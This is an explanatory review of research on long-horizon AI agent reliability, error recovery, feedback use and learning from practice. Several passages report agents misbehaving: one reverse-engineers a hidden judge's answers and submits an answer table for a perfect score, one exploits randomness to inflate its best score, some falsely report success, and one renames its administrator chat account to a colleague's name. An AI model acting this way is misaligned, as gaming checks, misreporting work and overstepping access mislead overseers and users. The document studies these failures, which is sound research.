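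Length doesn't affect every part of a job equally. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), Qwen3-8B processed a ledger of 400 records without reasoning first. For each record, it had to write the next number in sequence, add two figures and flag any code it had already seen. Over 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, it never got the numbering wrong, and its accuracy in addition showed no clear trend. But the risk of a first mistake with duplicate codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the ledger to 1.1% in the second.

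However, the model was no more likely in the second half to miss a code it had seen 5 or 40 steps earlier. The additional errors came from missing codes it had seen much further back and from wrongly flagging new codes as duplicates, which it did once in the first half and 39 times in the second. By then it had many more codes to remember, so the task itself had become harder.

When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before every record, the model lost count in all 20 runs, while its additions were much less affected, if at all. The model needs the previous number to continue the numbering, but it can do each addition from the current record alone.

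In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) varied the number of items and their length separately. They gave 16 models between 2 and 2,000 items, such as film reviews, and asked for an exact result, such as how many were positive. Every model had judged each item correctly when given that item alone. GPT-5 had the highest average success rate, at 82%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 60%, but all the models fell below 20% at 2,000 items.

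Chen and colleagues then more than doubled the length of the items by adding irrelevant sentences, this time without testing the four most expensive models. Success hardly changed. Across their tests, success had a correlation of −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with total length. With the number of items held fixed, success had almost no correlation with length.

The collapse at 2,000 items could happen even if models judged each item as carefully as before. A model that misjudges one item in a thousand, regardless of how many it receives, would judge all 2,000 correctly only 14% of the time. The drop in accuracy per question that Li and colleagues found is better evidence that models become less careful. They largely avoided this drop by putting the questions with the largest drops into smaller groups. Claude Opus 5 was then almost as accurate as when it answered one question at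 a time, and it wrote 24% less. This method requires knowing in advance which questions are vulnerable.

### Noticing and repairing mistakes

A failed attempt in the record also contains information about what to change. In *LEAF* (2026), a test in which language models control robots and have to recover from failures, keeping that information helped a great deal:

| Success rate | First attempt | Retries without the record | Retries with the record |
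|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 45% | 62% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% | 58% | 79% |

Of the cases with a single cause, 20% succeeded only when these models had the record, and 1% succeeded only when it was blank. This suggests that the main effect of reading about failures was not to cause more of them.

There is also some evidence that agents learn within a run. In the 727 runs with errors covered by *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error were better at recovering from later errors of the same type, but there was little sign that this helped with other types. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they repaired every error, 20.6% when they repaired none and 18.0% when they repaired only some. Easier tasks probably have errors that are easier to repair, so repair doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, partial repair seems to help little if one serious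 error remains.

The ability to recover from errors depends strongly on the model. According to *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026), smaller models are notably poor at it, though training on failed tool calls raised Qwen3-8B's recovery rate by 5.7 percentage points. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) deliberately caused tool errors while agents worked in GitLab, a system for managing software projects. Advice on recovery improved the results of GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, but the newer Sol and Claude models already completed the recoverable cases without it.

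The faults in Gupta's study produced explicit error messages. Agents do worse when they have to work out for themselves that something is wrong. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 sometimes falsely reported success in *LEAF*, and in 69% of those cases they had noticed something odd but dismissed it as normal.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The researchers had Claude read each run in full and trace the failure to the original error, which typically occurred 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on that evidence. Because the study includes only failed runs, it can't show how often agents catch their mistakes.

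A simple model can combine self-conditioning and repair. Suppose an agent has a 1% risk of error per step while its record is clean and a 5% risk once the record contains a mistake. At each step it also has some chance of finding and repairing any mistakes.

| Chance of repair per step | Runs with an unrepaired mistake after 100 steps | Average risk of error at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63% | 3.5% |
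| 1% | 43% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 9% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 2% | 1.1% |

In all four rows, the agent's earlier mistakes are equally likely to lead to new ones. Without repair, its average error rate more than triples in 100 steps, but a 10% chance of repair at each step keeps the rate almost flat. The same agent could therefore have a steady error rate when it runs tests after every change, but keep getting worse at work that nothing checks.

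### Recoverable and final errors

An error is recoverable if the agent can still discover it and undo its effects. A bug in unreleased code is usually recoverable, a payment may not be, and an email that someone has already read is not. In practice, it can be hard to tell which errors are recoverable. *SecondChance* (2026), a test built from agents' own errors, sorts them into errors that someone has repaired, errors that provably cannot be repaired under stated assumptions, and errors whose status is unknown.

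Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some software was stored. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator and renamed its account "Alex Turner". It sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The agent could have recovered by checking who had received the message. Restarting it from an earlier point would have removed its false belief, but the account would still have had the wrong name.

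Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough to recover in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. Returning to an earlier state can also add errors, because the agent may repeat a payment it has already made.

### Clearing and summarising the record

Deleting a mistake from an agent's record can help if the mistake changed nothing outside the record. In *The Cost of Failure*, removing one failed command from the household agent's record raised its success rate by 2.0 to 2.5 percentage points. Removing two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0 points, but in a different set of runs. Deletion also shortens the record, so not all of the gain comes from removing errors.

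If the mistake did change something, the record may be the agent's best evidence that something needs fixing. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models took over planning tasks in which another agent had already saved a wrong value, such as the wrong restaurant for one day of a weekly plan. The researchers measured how many of the next few entries ended up correct.

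The models got 50% right when the record was unedited. Accuracy fell to 44% when the researchers rewrote the record so that the earlier agent appeared to have saved the correct value, even though the record then contained the right answer. A note that pointed out the error and gave the correct value raised accuracy to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length.

In a second experiment, the agent had just changed some data in an everyday app. The researchers varied whether the change had really taken effect and whether the record reported success or failure. The models then completed the whole task at these rates:

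| | Record reports failure | Record reports success |
|---|---|---|
| Change did not take effect | 45% | 28% |
| Change took effect | 38% | 49% |

In both rows the models did better when the record was accurate. The researchers created the mismatches, so the results don't show how common such mismatches are. But in the planning tasks that supplied their first set of errors, agents declared 1,074 attempts finished, and 393 of those contained a wrong value. The software had confirmed only that the value was saved, not that it was right.

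Compaction, or summarising the record, can therefore improve or worsen an agent's performance. It shortens the record and can remove old failures that no longer matter. But a summary can also drop the user's earlier instructions, and one that wrongly lists a step as done may leave the agent worse off than the full record would. The safest time to start fresh is after someone has checked the work. In Zhao's arithmetic task, restarting from a verified value brought the error rate back down.

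Serval's ledger shows that a correct statement of the current position can help a model much more than neutral text does. When Serval changed one number in the record to be 10 too high, the model carried on from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the correct number came before every later record, the model recovered within two steps in all 20. Such a reminder also prevented every counting error in 20 runs with irrelevant text, whereas neutral text of the same length left errors in 19.

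A single reminder was much less reliable. Only four of the 15 runs that received one after losing count recovered and stayed correct to the end. Extra notes can also cause errors. Listing the codes the model had already seen reduced its mistakes with duplicates but made it lose count in every run. The reminders worked because Serval's software had the correct count, which an agent's harness often lacks.

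## How agents use feedback during a long run

On most long jobs, nobody can tell an agent the correct answer, so it has to judge its progress from failed tests, measurements or a client's comments. *EdgeBench*, from the AI research team at the Chinese company ByteDance, is the largest attempt to measure how agents use such feedback.

### Long tasks with a hidden judge

Of the collection's 134 tasks, 39 are in science and machine learning, 36 in software engineering, 19 in optimisation, 19 in professional work such as finance and law, and 13 in formal mathematics, and eight are games. An agent might have to rewrite the program Git in another language, audit insurance claims for fraud or play the dungeon game NetHack. The researchers chose tasks with so much room for improvement that no current agent could reach the top score.

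Agents get two kinds of feedback. They can run their own tests and simulations without limit. They can also submit their work to a judge, a separate program whose files they can't see. The judge runs hidden test cases and returns a score and sometimes a list of faults. At fixed intervals, the software scores a copy of the work without notifying the agent, so the researchers can follow the agent's progress between submissions.

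Five models attempted every task three times, for 12 hours each time. The experiments took about 38,000 hours, including longer runs on some tasks.

### A smooth average of jagged runs

The researchers tracked the best-so-far score in each run and averaged it over all the tasks. The averages closely follow this curve:

*S*(*t*) = *S*max / (1 + (*t*mid / *t*)^*β*)

Here *t* is how long the agent has been running, *S*max is the ceiling the score approaches, *t*mid is the time when the score reaches half that ceiling, and *β* sets how steep the curve is. Each doubling of *t* multiplies the ratio of points gained to points still missing from the ceiling by 2^*β*, which is 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.4 for GPT-5.5. METR's curve for success against task length has the same form, but it falls as tasks take humans longer, whereas this one rises as the agent runs longer.

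| | *S*max | *t*mid | *β* | Score after 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55 | 0.8 hours | 0.93 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 0.9 hours | 0.53 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52 | 1.2 hours | 0.49 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 63 | 4.8 hours | 0.44 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34 | 0.9 hours | 0.93 | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31.0 |

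Opus 4.8 earned about three-quarters of its final score in the first two hours and only 1.5 points in the last four. GLM-5.1 came fourth, but its score was still rising when the runs ended, so it has the highest fitted ceiling (*S*max). That ceiling is extrapolated far beyond any score it achieved, and the researchers warn against reading *S*max as an absolute limit.

The curve accounts for at least 99.7% of the variation in each model's average score over time. When fitted to only the first 6.5 hours, it predicted the rest of the 12 hours with a typical error of less than one point. It also fitted runs of 28 hours on 80 tasks and 72 hours on 18 tasks. The close fit is less surprising given that each model's average combines 402 curves, none of which can go down.

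Single runs look quite different from the smooth average curve. Some improve steadily, while others stay flat for hours and then jump. The curve fits better as more tasks are averaged, so, like the human power law, it describes a group rather than its individual members. It can't be used to predict when one agent on one project will next improve.

To explain the shape, the researchers propose that a task's score is made up of many small parts, and that solving one makes related parts easier. For example, once a program runs, its remaining bugs are much easier to find. Progress is therefore slow at first, when few parts are solved, and slows again near the end, when few are left. If *x* is the share of the ceiling reached, the rate of progress is proportional to *x*(1 − *x*). The researchers use the logarithm of time because they assume each further level of difficulty multiplies the searching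 needed.

This theory assumes that tasks progress at similar speeds and have no serious bottlenecks, which the researchers acknowledge may not be true. Three other S-shaped curves fit the data about as well as theirs, with typical errors for all four between 0.390 and 0.404 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers preferred their curve because of the mechanism behind it.

### How much luck could explain

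An agent that learned nothing could produce the same curve. Suppose it simply keeps trying, and every part of the score has a fixed chance per hour of turning up by luck, high for easy parts and low for hard ones. If those chances follow an exponential distribution across the parts, the average best-so-far score is

*S*(*t*) = *S*max · *t* / (*t* + *t*mid)

which is exactly the *EdgeBench* formula with a *β* of 1. Other mixtures of easy and hard parts produce any *β* between 0 and 1, and the fitted *β* is below 1 for all five models. The shape of the curve is therefore no evidence of learning. Mixtures of easy and hard tasks cause a similar problem with METR's task-length curves.

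Luck raised scores in practice. During development of the NetHack task, one agent noticed that more variable results gave it a better chance of a high score, so it removed the setting that kept its games the same. Its best score over 311 submissions was 1,501, but its average was 484.

METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to shorten the training time of a small language model. Training times vary a little by chance, so a useless change sometimes looks like an improvement. The best-so-far scores of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 rose during their runs, but their final programs were no faster than the starting program when METR timed them again.

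### One long run against six fresh starts

To separate learning from luck, ByteDance's researchers compared two ways for Opus 4.8 to spend 12 hours on each of 17 tasks. The agent either worked continuously, keeping its files, scores and history, or made six two-hour attempts from scratch, of which only the best counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points, and the best of the six fresh attempts averaged 36.1.

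If the continuous runs had improved only through repeated luck, they should not have had this advantage, so the agent was clearly building on what it had done earlier. But it had kept its finished work as well as any lessons, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects. Keeping finished work would lead to a better result even if the agent's skill didn't improve. Each fresh run also had to spend part of its two hours reading the instructions and getting a first version to work.

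The runs may also have differed in strategy. In a review of ways to measure agents, METR (2026) points out that someone who expects to work for a week will start differently from someone who expects to work for a day. The first two hours of a long run may therefore differ from a two-hour run.

A cleaner test would give a new agent the old files but none of the history. Another experiment in *EdgeBench* comes close. It compares one continuing session with the Ralph loop, in which the harness regularly starts a new session on the same files. Each new session reads a page of progress notes, to which the harness adds the judge's latest feedback. Over 14 tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 43.4 with the loop and 42.6 without it, and GPT-5.4 averaged 27.6 with the loop and 26.1 without it.

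Wiping the context every two hours or less therefore did no harm on average, although some of GPT-5.5's scores on individual tasks rose or fell by more than 20 points. For these two models, most of the value of experience seems to have been in the files and notes, much as the car plant's knowledge was in its equipment and procedures. The notes can contain lessons as well as a record of work done, so the experiment doesn't show how much the agents learned.

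The size of the context window made more difference to Opus 4.8. On 42 tasks, the researchers compared a window of 200,000 tokens with one of a million, with everything else the same. The larger window raised the score by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 points after 12. If it helped mainly by keeping old lessons available, the advantage should have grown as the history got longer. It may instead have helped the agent take in large programs or documents at the start. But a busy agent could also have filled the smaller window within two hours, so the early gain may still have come from keeping old lessons available.

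Longer histories don't always help. *Benchmark Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), which tested agents on requests from many fields, found that the accumulated history eventually made them unstable. It also found that agents often failed to choose the best of their several attempts at a task. ByteDance's judge removes the second problem because the agent can see which version scored highest. Without a judge, an agent that writes a good report in its ninth hour and spoils it in the tenth may hand in the spoiled version.

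The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that the benefit of a longer run depends on feedback. In its *More compute, more capability*, letting agents process up to ten million tokens of text instead of one million improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. On a test of health advice, where agents can do little to check their answers, every model stopped improving within its usual token limit. *EdgeBench* tasks are all designed to give informative feedback, so their curves probably overstate how much agents would gain from extra hours at a job without such feedback.

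### A run with 224 submissions

In one run, GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves, using data from the two LIGO detectors. The judge scored five parts of the result, including the shape of the signal at each detector and the motion of the two objects that produced it. Over 12 hours the agent raised its best score from 42.8 to 67.0, but only 27 of its 224 submissions improved that score by at least 0.1 points.

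| Part of the run | Submissions | Improved the best score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting a first version to work | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Locating the signal | 40 | 7 | 18% |
| Adjusting the model of the two objects | 17 | 5 | 29% |
| All other submissions | 156 | 12 | 8% |

Feedback influenced the order of the work. After four hours, the agent had stopped making progress with general changes to its signal processing. The judge's separate scores showed that the motion of the two objects was the largest remaining weakness, so the agent concentrated on their estimated masses. That part of the score rose from 64 to 89 in about an hour. The agent then moved on to the signal from one detector, whose score rose from about 47 to 95. It never did well on two other parts, which ended at 43 and 45.

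The easiest improvements were gone, so the falling share of useful submissions doesn't mean that the agent became careless. Many of the other 197 submissions were experiments rather than mistakes, and a human engineer who could get feedback as quickly and as often might try just as many things that don't work.

Agents can also use feedback to raise their scores without getting better at the task. In an early version of a task about the flow of liquid around a cylinder, the judge reported the error on every test case. One agent used these errors to work out the hidden answers over more than 400 submissions. It then submitted a table of the answers and got a perfect score of 1.000, while the best solution based on physics got 0.165. Someone who saw only the scores would have mistaken this for exceptionally fast learning. The researchers revised or removed the tasks where they found such tricks.

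### Does learning speed double every three months?

ByteDance's researchers also compared models released at different times. They picked 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored about the same, 6.87 points on average, and defined learning speed as the number of points a model gained in two hours. They argued that because the models started with similar scores, a larger gain should reflect faster learning rather than more knowledge.

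GPT-5.5 came out 221 days after GPT-5-Codex and improved its score by about eight times as much. On a line through the two leading models at each release date, the gain doubles about every three months. A larger share of the newer models' submissions improved the score, so their larger gains did not come only from submitting more often.

The improvement from one generation to the next is large, but several things other than faster learning could have contributed to it:

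- **Hidden knowledge.** A first score of 7 out of 100 may mean only that the program barely ran. Two models can both get this score when one of them already knows the right method and needs a single error message to put it to use.
- **General ability.** AISI found that newer models gain more from extra computing in several fields, partly because they can solve harder problems and solve them more reliably. A model that can do the harder parts of a task will gain more points after its first attempt, even if it learns nothing from the feedback.
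- **Faster machines.** The two hours are clock time. A model that writes faster, or runs on less crowded servers, gets more work done.
- **Luck.** The researchers compared fresh starts with a continuous run only for Opus 4.8. For the other models, nobody knows how much of the two-hour gain would have come from repeated attempts.

The estimate is also based on only seven months of releases and a small set of tasks. An eightfold increase is easier from a very small gain than from a large one. The doubling cannot continue for long on these tasks, because a model that starts at 7 points can gain at most 93. The two-hour limit may also affect the result. When AISI raised the limit on its own cybersecurity tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the trend in time horizons became about 60% steeper.

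Newer models get much further in two hours on tasks where all models start badly, but this doesn't necessarily show that they learn faster. In Epoch AI's board game, newer models scored higher from the first game but gained no more from practice.

### Errors that the scores don't count

*EdgeBench* does not measure the error rate per step, and an agent's score can rise for 12 hours whether that rate falls, stays level or increases. Suppose that one change in eight is an improvement throughout the run, and that the agent discards the rest. Its score will keep rising although it is no more accurate at the end than at the start. The judge makes this possible, because a bad change has no lasting effect on the score once the agent has gone back to its best version.

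The closest measure to an error rate in the published results is the share of submissions that set a new best score. But that share also falls when a good solution is hard to improve, and it ignores the size of each improvement. GPT-5.4 had the highest share of the five models, yet finished nine points behind GPT-5.5. To find out whether agents make fewer errors as a run goes on, researchers would have to check individual steps or give agents the same piece of work early and late in the run.

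Technical faults can also make an agent appear to stop learning. GPT-5.4 had far more service interruptions than GPT-5.5, especially after the sixth hour. The researchers left these interruptions in because an agent at work would face them too.

The researchers also did not publish experts' scores after two, four or 12 hours, though they recorded how many hours experts needed for some of the tasks. Opus 4.8's progress slowed sharply after a few hours, and without those scores we can't tell whether a person would have kept improving or run out of ideas on the same tasks.

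### People and agents with more time

Researchers have compared people and agents over time on other tasks. The first prominent comparison was RE-Bench (2024), a set of AI research problems. According to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025), the best AI systems scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high. Those systems are now out of date, but more recent agents have shown the same pattern.

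In *Humans Don't Just Sample*, Mang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a two-week programming contest from 2022, before modern coding agents could have helped the contestants. The contestants wrote programs to solve a geometric puzzle with no known best solution, and could submit improved versions throughout. Mang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 the same problem in five 24-hour runs.

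They also worked out how fast scores should improve through luck alone. If one competitor makes *a* independent attempts and an equally skilled one makes *b*, the first has the best result with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). A competitor with twice as many attempts should therefore win two times out of three. Each doubling adds about 120 points on the Elo scale, which chess uses to turn win rates into ratings. An agent whose rating rises faster than this is improving more than repeated independent attempts would explain.

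The agents improved quickly in the first few hours, but by the end of the day they were gaining less than expected from repeated sampling. The leading contestants started more slowly but improved for days, eventually faster than expected from repeated sampling, and finished far ahead of the agents.

This comparison covers a single contest and somewhat favours the people. Mang and colleagues selected the top 10 and top 50 from the final standings, so contestants who stopped improving early were less likely to be included. The agents also had one day, while the contestants had two weeks. The agents' progress had levelled off by the end of that day, but agents have made late breakthroughs in runs on other tasks.

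METR compared people and agents by cost instead of time. In its NanoGPT experiment, models worked for up to five days and spent up to $10,000 each, mostly on computing for their trials. From interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates, METR calculated that people needed about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, to cut the training time by 1%. At that rate, METR calculated that people would match Opus 4.8 on a budget of $3,300 and GPT-5.5 on a budget of $2,300. The agents did better than people on smaller budgets and worse on larger ones.

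These amounts depend heavily on the human estimate. The crossing point for Opus 4.8 falls to $120 if a 1% improvement costs people $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if it costs $10,000. METR drew its human line by assuming that people's progress per dollar stays constant, not by tracking anyone's work over time.

The experiment suggests why agents slow down. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the program, mostly by trying different values for a few settings. The competition's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", although some were good enough to accept. METR compares an agent to an apple picker who can reach only the lower branches. It clears them quickly, and a second run doesn't help much because it finds the same apples. People are slower but can reach higher. On this account, an agent can stop improving because it has run out of the kinds of improvement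 it can find, even if it makes no more errors than before.

People also did much better than agents in *UltraHorizon*, where participants have to discover hidden rules through long exploration. Simply giving the agents more room to work did not close the gap. METR thinks agents' scores level off sooner than people's on most tasks today, but notes that this could change.

None of these studies shows where the crossing point is for the newest agents. METR's cost comparison did not include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends and checks its own work more reliably than its predecessor, which could let it keep improving for longer.

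## Repeated practice at an unfamiliar task: agents and people compared

In the long runs of *EdgeBench*, agents kept the files they had already written, so a rising score didn't prove that they had learned anything. Playing a game again from the beginning avoids this problem, because the player keeps only the lessons from earlier games. The game also has to be unfamiliar, because if a model's training data included good strategies for it, a better score may come from recalling them rather than from practice.

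### No improvement in July 2026

Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests learning with Earthborne Rangers, a little-known card-based board game in which a player explores a wilderness. Agents repeatedly played the first five in-game days, which take a person two to four hours and offer up to 21 objectives. They had the rulebook, a card database, a map and a folder for notes. They knew that only the last fifth of their games would count, so they could experiment in the earlier ones.

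GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better after 30 games than at the start, and completed far fewer objectives than the 20 an experienced human player completed. The game's closest equivalent to an error rate is "fatigue", which a player takes by ignoring hostile creatures and obstacles. Fatigue removes cards from the player's 24-card deck, and the in-game day ends when the deck runs out.

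| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |

These figures fit the formula 24 / (1 + fatigue), as if each round also used up one card. Measured in rounds, the agents were only a quarter of the way from random play to expert play. Epoch AI thought the main limit on their scores was their failure to improve at these basic tactics.

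Agents also experimented too little. A player builds a new deck before each game, and the strongest deck's maximum score may be twice the weakest's. There are 32 broad types of deck, but every model played at least half of its practice games with a single type, and some never tried another. Opus 4.8 tried only a fifth to a quarter as many decks as the older GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1.

Suppose four of the 32 types are much better than the rest. A player who picks one at random and keeps it has a 12.5% chance of having a good one. Trying eight different types raises the chance of using at least one good one to 70%, though a single unlucky game could still make a good type look weak.

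Gemini 3.1 Pro even cut its practice short. It ended games 21 to 24, the last before scoring began, as quickly as it could.

Epoch AI then gave the agents a strategy guide containing all the advice that one experienced player could think of. The guide helped them complete 2 to 3.5 more objectives, depending on the model. Poor notes were therefore part of the problem, but agents with the guide still played much worse than the expert. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more, although following such instructions requires less understanding of the game.

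### GPT-6 Astra and the banned card

Within three months, however, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page listing the work of one of the researchers behind the test. It used a single card that let it avoid much of the game's difficulty, including managing fatigue and travelling efficiently. Earlier models had used the card without discovering how powerful it was.

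*Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* explains that Epoch AI banned the card in September because it wanted to measure learning across the whole game rather than the discovery of one trick. The ban did not significantly change the scores of several other leading models.

Discovering the card's full potential may have been a kind of learning. An employee who finds a legitimate shortcut has become better at the job, and the best human player in Epoch AI's study used the same card. But a model could also work out the trick by reading the card database before its first game, so we can't tell from a perfect score whether it needed any practice.

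The ban also makes it harder to compare agents with that player, because agents can no longer use a card that helped the player complete all 21 objectives, the highest human score.

### The first substantial gains

To separate the effect of practice from ability, Epoch AI compares two kinds of run. In the first, an agent plays eight practice games and then two that count. In the second, it plays only the two that count and is told to score as high as possible right away. The agent's learning score is its best result in the first kind of run minus its best result in the second. An agent that reaches 12 objectives with practice and 9 without it has a learning score of 3.

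By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one experimental setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 then became the first models to improve substantially over ten games, according to Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*. Opus 5.5's gain came from only one setting, which may be why Ou did not count that model as the first.

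The July result therefore no longer describes the best models. Ten games would take a person 20 to 40 hours, so these agents now improve over about as much practice as a person gets in a first week at work. Epoch AI has observed that more capable models take better notes and gain more from practice, which fits the idea that an agent can learn without changing its weights.

For the human comparison, the test's creators recruited 15 people through their own networks in July and August. Two dropped out. The others had varying experience with games, including this one, and played through a text interface similar to the agents'. Epoch AI paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, plus a bonus of 25% for reaching 10 objectives or 50% for reaching 15.

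Epoch AI measured how much people learned by subtracting their best score in the first two games from their best in the final two, because it couldn't erase a person's memory and test the same beginner twice. People knew that the early games didn't count, so they might have experimented more and scored lower than they could have. Epoch AI saw no sign of careless play in the records, but if they did score lower for this reason, the results would exaggerate how much people learned and make the agents look further behind than they are.

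Using the better of two scores can also create an apparent gain. If an agent's scores become more variable, the better of two will tend to rise even if the average doesn't. If the scores follow a bell curve and their standard deviation increases from one objective to three, the better score would rise by about 1.1 objectives on average.

How an agent handles its history can affect its score as much as practice does. In August, Epoch AI compared compacting the history at 250,000 tokens with waiting until the context window was about 90% full. GPT-5.5 scored 2.8 more objectives with early compaction, while Claude Fable 5 scored 2.5 fewer. A poorly chosen compaction setting could therefore hide a typical gain from learning.

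An outside audit by Generality Labs made a related criticism in July. It found that agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. The auditors wanted Epoch AI to make agents reorganise their notes regularly, give them more games and warn them before compaction. Epoch AI declined to require reorganisation or give warnings because it considers agents' management of their own notes part of the ability it wants to measure. It did try runs of 18 games, but dropped them because the extra practice had little effect.

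### Exploration and repetition

A single game may suit some players unusually well. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 text games for *Learn2Play Bench*, with hidden rules that often contradict common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Agents played each of the 15 easier games five times in a row and each of the five harder ones ten times, and they did the whole series in three separate trials.

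The researchers also recruited 21 to 30 college students for each game. They published results for the best one, three and five students in each game, ranked by each student's highest score. All scores are on a common scale, and the five harder games count for half of the total.

| Player | Highest score | Average score | Gain from early to late games | Rise per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 | 5.2 |
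| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 | 5.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 | 1.8 |
| Best student | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 | 7.3 |
| Best five students | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 | 4.6 |

Averaged over all 20 games, each game's best student reached a higher peak than any agent, though Opus 5.5 did better in some games. The students' figure is the best of more than 20 people, while the agents' figures are averages of their trials. Opus 5.5 and Astra beat the average of the best five students on all four measures. The results therefore support a human advantage only for exceptional players, and the average student probably learned less than the leading agents.

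As a control, the researchers ran Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 in a version that forgot everything between games and so could not learn. Kimi K3 gained 0.3 points and Opus 5 lost 5.1, which gives an idea of how much chance affects these results. Differences of a few points between agents could therefore be due to chance, but the gains of more than 20 points are too large to dismiss as chance.

The best three students varied their approach more than the agents did. When a game repeated exactly, the similarity between the actions in consecutive attempts averaged 0.54 for these students and 0.66 for agents. After a worse game, the students set a new personal best in the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents.

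Li, Qiu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people recover better from setbacks, but it may partly result from how they chose the students. Selecting people for high peak scores favours those who set new records, and a player who starts with low scores has more records left to break. The comparison also included weak models among the agents. The difference in how much players varied their actions is harder to explain this way.

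In GEMFORGE, where players combine ingredients into gems, an agent using Opus 5 concluded after several failures that more valuable gems were impossible, and it kept making the ones it knew. In another run, an automatic memory method turned one failed combination into a rule against many untested ones, including one that would have worked. The best students did better than Opus 5.5 in this game and in another called GRAPEVINE. The researchers attribute this to the students' greater willingness to look for new strategies.

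Opus 5.5 did better in REDEYE, which requires a long sequence of correct steps to rescue passengers, and in MODEL AUDITOR, where agents wrote programs to work out the hidden rules. Some students tested less or stopped testing in later games of MODEL AUDITOR, perhaps because it was tedious.

Knowing the rules wasn't always enough to plan well. In HAUNTED INN, Opus 5 correctly listed which rooms were unsafe for which guests, but then assigned rooms one at a time until a later guest had no safe room. On its next attempt, it reserved rooms for the guests with the fewest options. We would hope for similar improvement from a new employee, who may understand an instruction before learning how to plan around it.

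Exploration also lowers average scores. Over all the games, the best students' peak scores were 4.2 points higher than those of Opus 5.5, but their average scores were 7.5 points lower. An employer who can discard failed attempts, as in product design, may prefer the students' pattern, while one who cannot discard them, as in customer service, may prefer the agent's.

### Remembering an answer or learning a rule

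An agent can improve at a repeated game by memorising which choices worked, without understanding why. To test this, the researchers changed the characters, objects or layouts between games but kept the underlying rules the same. They compared how fast agents improved with and without these changes.

| Agent | Rise per game, same version repeated | Rise per game, details changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
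| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.9 | 2.2 |

Claude Sonnet 5 improved faster than Opus 5 when the same version of a task repeated, but much more slowly when the details changed. In a game about office politics, Opus 5 applied what it had learned about earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 went back to testing preferences with each new boss. Some agents kept choosing the same position on a menu after the dishes had moved. Fast improvement on identical repetitions can therefore overstate how much an agent would learn in a job where each case is a little different.

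How much a model learned also depended on its harness. Opus 5 gained 21.3 points in OpenCode, a general-purpose harness, and 27.1 in Anthropic's own Claude Code. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 14.5 points in OpenCode and 22.2 in OpenAI's Codex.

### A higher first score or a steeper curve

Qwen 3.8 Max gained more from practice than Opus 5.5 but never caught up. If both improved steadily, their averages and gains imply that Opus 5.5 rose from about 50 to 73 points and Qwen from about 39 to 64. Opus 5.5 would be the better choice for a short assignment even if Qwen's slightly faster improvement was real.

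A high first score also leaves less room to improve. A player who starts with 18 of the 21 objectives in Earthborne Rangers can add at most 3, while one who starts with 5 can add 16. A beginner may therefore improve faster than an expert who learns just as well. To compare learning fairly, researchers need players with similar first scores or a game in which every player has plenty of room to improve.

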